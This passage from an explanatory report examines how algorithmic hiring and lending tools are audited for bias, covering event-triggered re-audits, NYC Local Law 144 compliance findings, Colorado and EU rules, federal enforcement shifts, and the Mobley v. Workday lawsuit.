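- **Any new version.** The vendor or deployer replays stored applications. If the prompt or language model has changed, it also repeats the paired tests.
- **A new cutoff.** The deployer recalculates selection rates from stored scores before using it.
- **A new job, region or type of loan.** The auditor measures selection rates for the new applicants separately, and checks whether the scores still predict performance or repayment.
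- **An alarm from continuous monitoring, or a cluster of complaints.** The auditor looks for the cause and repeats the full audit if the system is responsible.
- **A year without any of these events.** The deployer commissions a full audit anyway, because its logs may have missed something.

The company should set the thresholds in advance. For example, its contract with the vendor could forbid any update that lowers a group's impact ratio by more than 0.03 on stored applications, until an auditor has reviewed it.

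Courts have also sometimes tied checks to specific events. Liu cites a 2024 settlement with SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, that requires a third party to validate any new screening score before the company uses it. By contrast, a 2022 settlement with Meta required a compliance report every four months, whether or not anything had changed.

### What current rules require

New York City's yearly audit requirement follows the calendar, so an update to the tool doesn't bring the next audit forward.

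Colorado dropped its requirement for regular impact assessments before it took effect. According to Liu, the state's 2024 act would have required an assessment at deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The replacement act, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, instead requires notices and records starting on January 1, 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

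Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a "material update" as one that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the system's relevant outputs or performance, or its stated intended use. The definition excludes routine maintenance and bug fixes that have no such effect. The developer must notify deployers of material updates "within a reasonable time" and keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. After an adverse decision, applicants can ask for the system's version number, if it has one.

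These records would let an auditor match decisions to versions, which was often impossible with New York's published audits. But the act doesn't require anyone to test whether an update changed the results for a protected group. A developer could also overlook an update that greatly affects one group. Suppose an update changes 100 of 10,000 decisions, or 1%. If all 100 involve Black applicants and 500 of the applicants are Black, a fifth of the Black applicants get a different result.

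The European Union's AI Act treats systems that analyse CVs or assess loan applications as high-risk (Euronews, 2025). According to Liu, when someone substantially modifies a system, the act requires a new conformity assessment to check that the system meets the act's legal requirements. It also requires the provider to collect performance data throughout the system's life, but doesn't specify what result should lead to a review.

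These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation published on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules for this category of high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

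Liu points out that none of these rules requires an audit when the market changes, and argues that they should, because a system's fairness can change while the system stays the same. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a yearly deadline, since regulators and companies could disagree about whether the market had changed enough to require an audit. Keeping the yearly audit as a minimum and adding event-based checks would avoid leaving the timing entirely to the company.

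### The cost of repeated audits

Vendors can reasonably object to repeating a full audit after every update. Ajarra and Basu cite research showing that a comprehensive audit can take several months. A vendor that updates its tool every month would release several more versions before the first audit was finished. If each update required a new audit, the vendor might also delay an update that made the tool fairer.

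This is a better argument against repeating every step of the audit than against testing updates at all. Once a vendor has built a replay test, running it on another version takes little work, and the auditor can concentrate on updates that change the results. The auditor can put off repeating the interviews with disabled applicants or the validation study unless the update affects what they examined.

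A small employer with 20 female applicants a month may have no statistician and too little data for useful monitoring. It can still log versions and settings, store applications where privacy law allows, and require its vendor to rerun them on each new version before updating. The vendor can also monitor pooled data from similar employers, which would reveal a fault in the shared software sooner. Pooled monitoring won't detect a change in one employer's applicants or cutoff, so the employer has to report those changes itself.

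## What follows from an audit: publication, enforcement and liability

An audit can find a disparity without obliging anyone to fix it. Suppose a hiring tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. In New York City, the employer has to publish that figure but may keep using the tool. A bank with a similar gap in loan approvals may have to explain it to an examiner. In either case, a rejected woman may be able to sue if she learns that software scored her.

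### What employers published in New York

Local Law 144 relies mainly on publication. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with poor results, and employers to demand fairer tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether applicants could find the results. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for bias audits and for the notices that tell applicants about automated tools. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

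| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages when looking for an audit, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for employers such as shops and restaurants.

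The missing audits don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that its recruiters' opinions outweigh the tool's score, in which case the law doesn't cover the tool. Or it might have posted the audit where the students didn't look. The researchers use "null compliance" to describe this situation, where an outsider can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that the law doesn't cover. When Consumer Reports contacted the employers for the study, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

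Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold. Auditors interviewed for the companion study, *Auditing Work*, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. This evidence is consistent with employers selectively publishing good results, but it doesn't prove that they do.

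In Gerchick and colleagues' later and larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between this and the reassuring figure comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If 9 in every 386 ratios are low and the low ones occur at random, a full audit with 23 ratios has about a 42% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

### Why an employer might keep an audit private

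The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical yearly maximum at $547,500, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days. However, the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.70 gives a plaintiff evidence for the first step of such a suit. No federal agency has promised to protect employers from liability for what they publish under a local law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an employer with a bad result to keep it private and risk the fine.

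The law also often puts pressure on the wrong company. The employer has to publish the audit, but the vendor controls the model and often the data. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party, and others said that nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access to data. If the audit finds a gap, the employer has to persuade the vendor to fix it, and the law doesn't require the vendor to agree.

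Some auditors disagreed about what independence meant. Several worked for companies they already had a relationship with, and interviewees reported that some employers had another internal department do the audit and called it independent. Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they gave clients advice, which they thought an auditor should never do.

The law had some useful effects inside companies. Auditors described clients who first denied a bad result, then despaired and finally accepted it. One said the audit had given staff a single document about the system and a shared language for discussing it. These are the auditors' own accounts. *Auditing Work* found no sign that applicants' outcomes had much influence on the audits.

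### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

New York City enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, but applicants who don't know that a tool exists have no reason to complain about it. *Null Compliance* reports that the researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were not proven violations, and the staff faced the same uncertainty about which employers the law covers. Even so, the difference suggests that the department was not looking closely.

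The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and made 13 recommendations. The department promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI expects stricter enforcement, but it sells bias audits and benefits if employers expect the same. It is unclear whether the promises led to any fines in 2026.

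New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may produce better evidence, but it doesn't oblige any employer to publish an audit.

### Why lenders tested their models

Bank examiners don't have to wait for a complaint. In interviews by Black and colleagues, the prospect of an examination influenced both whether lenders acted and what they did. One lawyer said that the institution searched for less discriminatory models and documented the search mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam", and that it worried less about litigation.

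Enforcement against other companies helped too. Another lawyer described a fair lending team that used news of each settlement to argue for higher standards at its own firm. An interviewee familiar with insurance, where regular bias testing was not common, thought insurers would start testing only if someone required it.

Fair lending staff owe their jobs to regulation, so they may overstate its importance, and the study had no comparison group of similar lenders without examiners. Examinations are also a threat partly because formal enforcement can follow, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. But the participants' explanation is more believable because the lenders in the study all had fair lending units, while earlier research found that companies outside these laws often have no equivalent.

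Lenders can also do well in examinations by producing good paperwork. An engineer said many institutions want "a credible performance" of searching for a fairer model, which is very different from wanting to find one. Because examinations are confidential, outsiders can't check whether a lender was really trying to find one. But confidentiality may also help, since it lets a lender show an examiner a bad result without giving it to every potential plaintiff.

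### What changed in federal enforcement

Supervision depends on the priorities of the government in office. Black and colleagues describe a memo in which the CFPB said it would no longer examine lenders for bias "based solely on statistical evidence". When a model never receives an applicant's race, statistics are often the only evidence of a disparity, so in practice the memo ended most reviews of disparate impact before the bureau had changed any regulation.

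In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, in an executive order titled *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The CFPB removed that liability from its ECOA regulation in July 2026.

None of these steps repealed a statute:

- **Employment.** Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue under it.
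- **Housing and mortgages.** The Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.
- **Other credit.** The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact too, and lenders can now cite the new rule when they argue that it doesn't.

Lenders also have to plan beyond the current administration, because ECOA generally allows five years to sue. If a bank rejects a borrower in December 2026, she may be able to sue until December 2031, almost three years into another president's term. A bank that stopped testing in 2026 would then have to defend its model without any test records from the time.

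The change also offers a rough test of the interview study's conclusion. If examinations were the main reason for testing, lenders should now be testing less. The interviews took place too early to show whether testing has fallen.

### Earnest and the role of the states

State governments can enforce their own laws regardless of federal priorities. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One model used the default rate among former students of each applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also objected to a rule that had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

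The settlement doesn't establish that Earnest broke the law, but it required Earnest to pay and to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models. The state treated the lack of testing as part of the problem, which weakens the argument that a company is safest if it doesn't test its models.

The settlement also shows the limits of relying on states. It bound one lender, after the fact, in a state whose attorney general was willing to bring a case. Borrowers in other states may have no equivalent protection.

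### The lawsuit against Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed a closely watched lawsuit over Workday's hiring software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

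#### Whether applicants can sue a vendor

Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so he first had to show that he could sue it. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that this theory covers what Workday's own AI does but not criteria set by an employer. The employer is responsible for a rule it sets, such as rejecting everyone without a driving licence, but Workday may share responsibility if its model ranks older applicants lower.

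In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join his age claim. The ruling was only preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard for it as a "low bar". The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on measuring adverse impact from AI, which it later deleted.

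In June 2026, Lin let claims against Workday proceed under California's employment discrimination law, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer it works for is liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

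#### The motions now before the court

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If she agrees, each of those people would have to sue separately. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

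According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

An applicant's run of rejections is weak evidence of bias, because most job applications fail anyway. According to the plaintiffs, employers received over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about 8 offers per 100 applications. If someone has an 8% chance of an offer each time, the probability of 20 rejections in a row is 0.92²⁰, or 19%. If a biased tool halved the chance to 4%, that probability would rise to 44%. A person with 20 rejections therefore can't tell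 whether a biased tool reduced their chances. At 8%, 100 rejections in a row would be very unlikely, but 8% is an average, and individual applicants' chances vary widely.

Both sides need the hiring records to settle the question, but neither has presented an analysis of them by age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not do one because the data they obtained contain no ages. Workday had earlier told the court that it had no data on applicants' group membership for evaluating bias in the models at issue (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, N.D. Cal. 2025). The plaintiffs then asked for its customers' applicant data. The court refused because Workday has no legal right to demand those data from its customers, some of whom had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

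Workday also argues that a court could judge its responsibility only job by job, because employers configure the tools differently. The argument has some statistical merit, since pooled results can hide disparities in individual jobs or show disparities that the individual jobs don't have. But few rejected applicants could pay for an expert to analyse a single job, so if each job required a separate lawsuit, most jobs might go unexamined.

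The case has also moved slowly. In January 2026, Lin (2026) questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to commit the resources needed to gather the evidence, and said they had been "asleep at the wheel". Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and some of the software he encountered may have changed several times since.

### Bias tests as evidence in court

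A plaintiff can use a low impact ratio as evidence of a disparity, and a company can use a high one to dispute it. A company that found a gap, looked for alternatives and changed its model has a better defence than one that found the same gap and did nothing. Some companies' lawyers turned down audits by O'Neil's firm because the findings could be used against the companies.

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that plaintiffs could not see Workday's tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had also not submitted the tests to a regulator.

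The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed. Lin upheld the ruling in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for lawyers who defend employers, warns that a company risks losing the protection as soon as it tells a court that its tests found no bias.

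The protection covers the lawyers' choices about which data to test and how, but not necessarily the raw hiring records. Suppose a vendor's lawyers select 30 jobs, test them and find adverse impact in five. The plaintiffs may not be able to get the list of those five, but they could find the same jobs if they got the records and repeated the analysis. As the dispute over customer data shows, getting the records can be harder than repeating the analysis.

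Beeler did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it had filed with federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. These reports may show whether Workday had reason to suspect a disparity. They cover only Workday, so they can't show how the tools performed at thousands of other employers.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but defence lawyers are already recommending it as a model. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep privileged tests separate from those they run to comply with regulations. A company could then investigate its worst problems in private and publish a narrower audit that meets the legal minimum. Readers of the published audit can ask whether the company ran other tests, but they may not get an answer.

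Privilege also has a reasonable purpose, because some companies would stop testing if plaintiffs could obtain every result. As a compromise, ECOA lets a lender keep the results of certain self-tests confidential if it takes corrective action when they reveal a likely violation. The regulation limits this privilege to tests that create new information, such as paired applications. The privilege doesn't cover an analysis of the lender's existing loan files, so it protects few of the statistical tests that lenders run most often.

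### Duties in other places

Other governments have mostly chosen not to copy New York City's published audit. The dates below are those that applied in early December 2026.

| Place | Applies from | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California | October 1, 2025 | Employment rules confirm that discrimination law covers automated systems; employers must keep related records for four years |
| New Jersey | December 2025 | Rules explain how state law on disparate impact applies, including to automated tools |
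| Illinois | January 1, 2026 | Employers must not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must give notice when they use it in employment decisions |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | Employers can't use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Developers and deployers must give notices and keep records |
| European Union | December 2, 2027 | High-risk hiring and credit systems must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight |

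California's rules deal most directly with audits. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, and a court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that tested every job last month and replaced a biased model would have a stronger defence than one with a three-year-old audit of pooled data. Even excellent testing doesn't guarantee that the employer will win. The rules also discourage secrecy, because an employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to reveal them.

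Illinois law leaves employers to work out how to avoid discrimination. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) presents the law's notice requirement as part of a wider move towards transparency. Notices can alert applicants to something they can ask about, but they don't measure a disparity.

A provision in Connecticut's SB 5 prevents employers from blaming software for discrimination. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. An applicant would still have to prove discrimination, so the law's effect may depend on whether she can get the data to do so.

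The EU's approach is closer to product safety regulation. The provider of a hiring or credit system must examine its training data for possible bias, but it normally assesses its own compliance, without an independent auditor. The penalties are much larger than New York City's. A company that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the limit may be lower for a smaller company. The rules do not yet apply, so nobody knows how often authorities will impose such fines.

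### Choosing between audits, examinations and lawsuits

The best argument for mandatory audits is that they produce evidence before anyone sues. Without New York City's Local Law 144, Gerchick and colleagues would have had no collection of impact ratios to study. A mandatory audit also gives a company's staff a reason to ask for data that a vendor might otherwise refuse to provide. But the law let employers decide whether it applied to them, exposed those who published bad results to lawsuits, and required no one to correct a problem. Few employers published audits, as could be expected under those terms, so the low publication rate is weak evidence of how a stricter audit law would work.

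Supervision puts more pressure on companies to explain and correct a disparity, and the examiner can see details that would be unsafe to publish, such as results for a job with only three Black applicants. Its main weakness is that a new administration can stop it almost immediately. Extending it to hiring would also be expensive, because a financial regulator can visit a limited number of large lenders, whereas New York City alone has many thousands of employers. Examining vendors would be more practical, since one vendor's model may screen applicants for hundreds of employers. The examiner would still need records from some of those employers to see how they set cutoffs.

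Some people object to both approaches. The Department of Justice argues that rules based on unequal outcomes push employers towards race-conscious decisions. This objection applies more strongly to a pass mark than to measurement, because an employer can publish a ratio and defend a valid test without changing anyone's result. Employers also object to the cost, which matters most for small companies with too few applicants to learn much from an audit. Others object that lawsuits already punish discrimination. That is hard to accept as a complete answer, because the plaintiffs in the Workday case have spent years arguing over who holds the data, and most rejected applicants will never find out that they have a claim.

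A better system would probably combine parts of all three. Every employer would register each covered tool it uses, so a missing audit would no longer be ambiguous. Vendors would have to supply the data. The employer would publish a summary and give a regulator the detailed results in confidence, including those for individual jobs. A company that found a problem and corrected it promptly could receive some protection from penalties. Applicants should still be able to claim for harm the problem had already caused, because full immunity would encourage companies to test after the damage was done.

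No jurisdiction seems to have tried this combination, so its costs are uncertain. Registration would be a cheap first step. If New York City had required each employer to declare which tools it used and why it considered any exempt, the students could have counted the missing audits, and the city could have checked a sample of the exemptions without waiting for a complaint.
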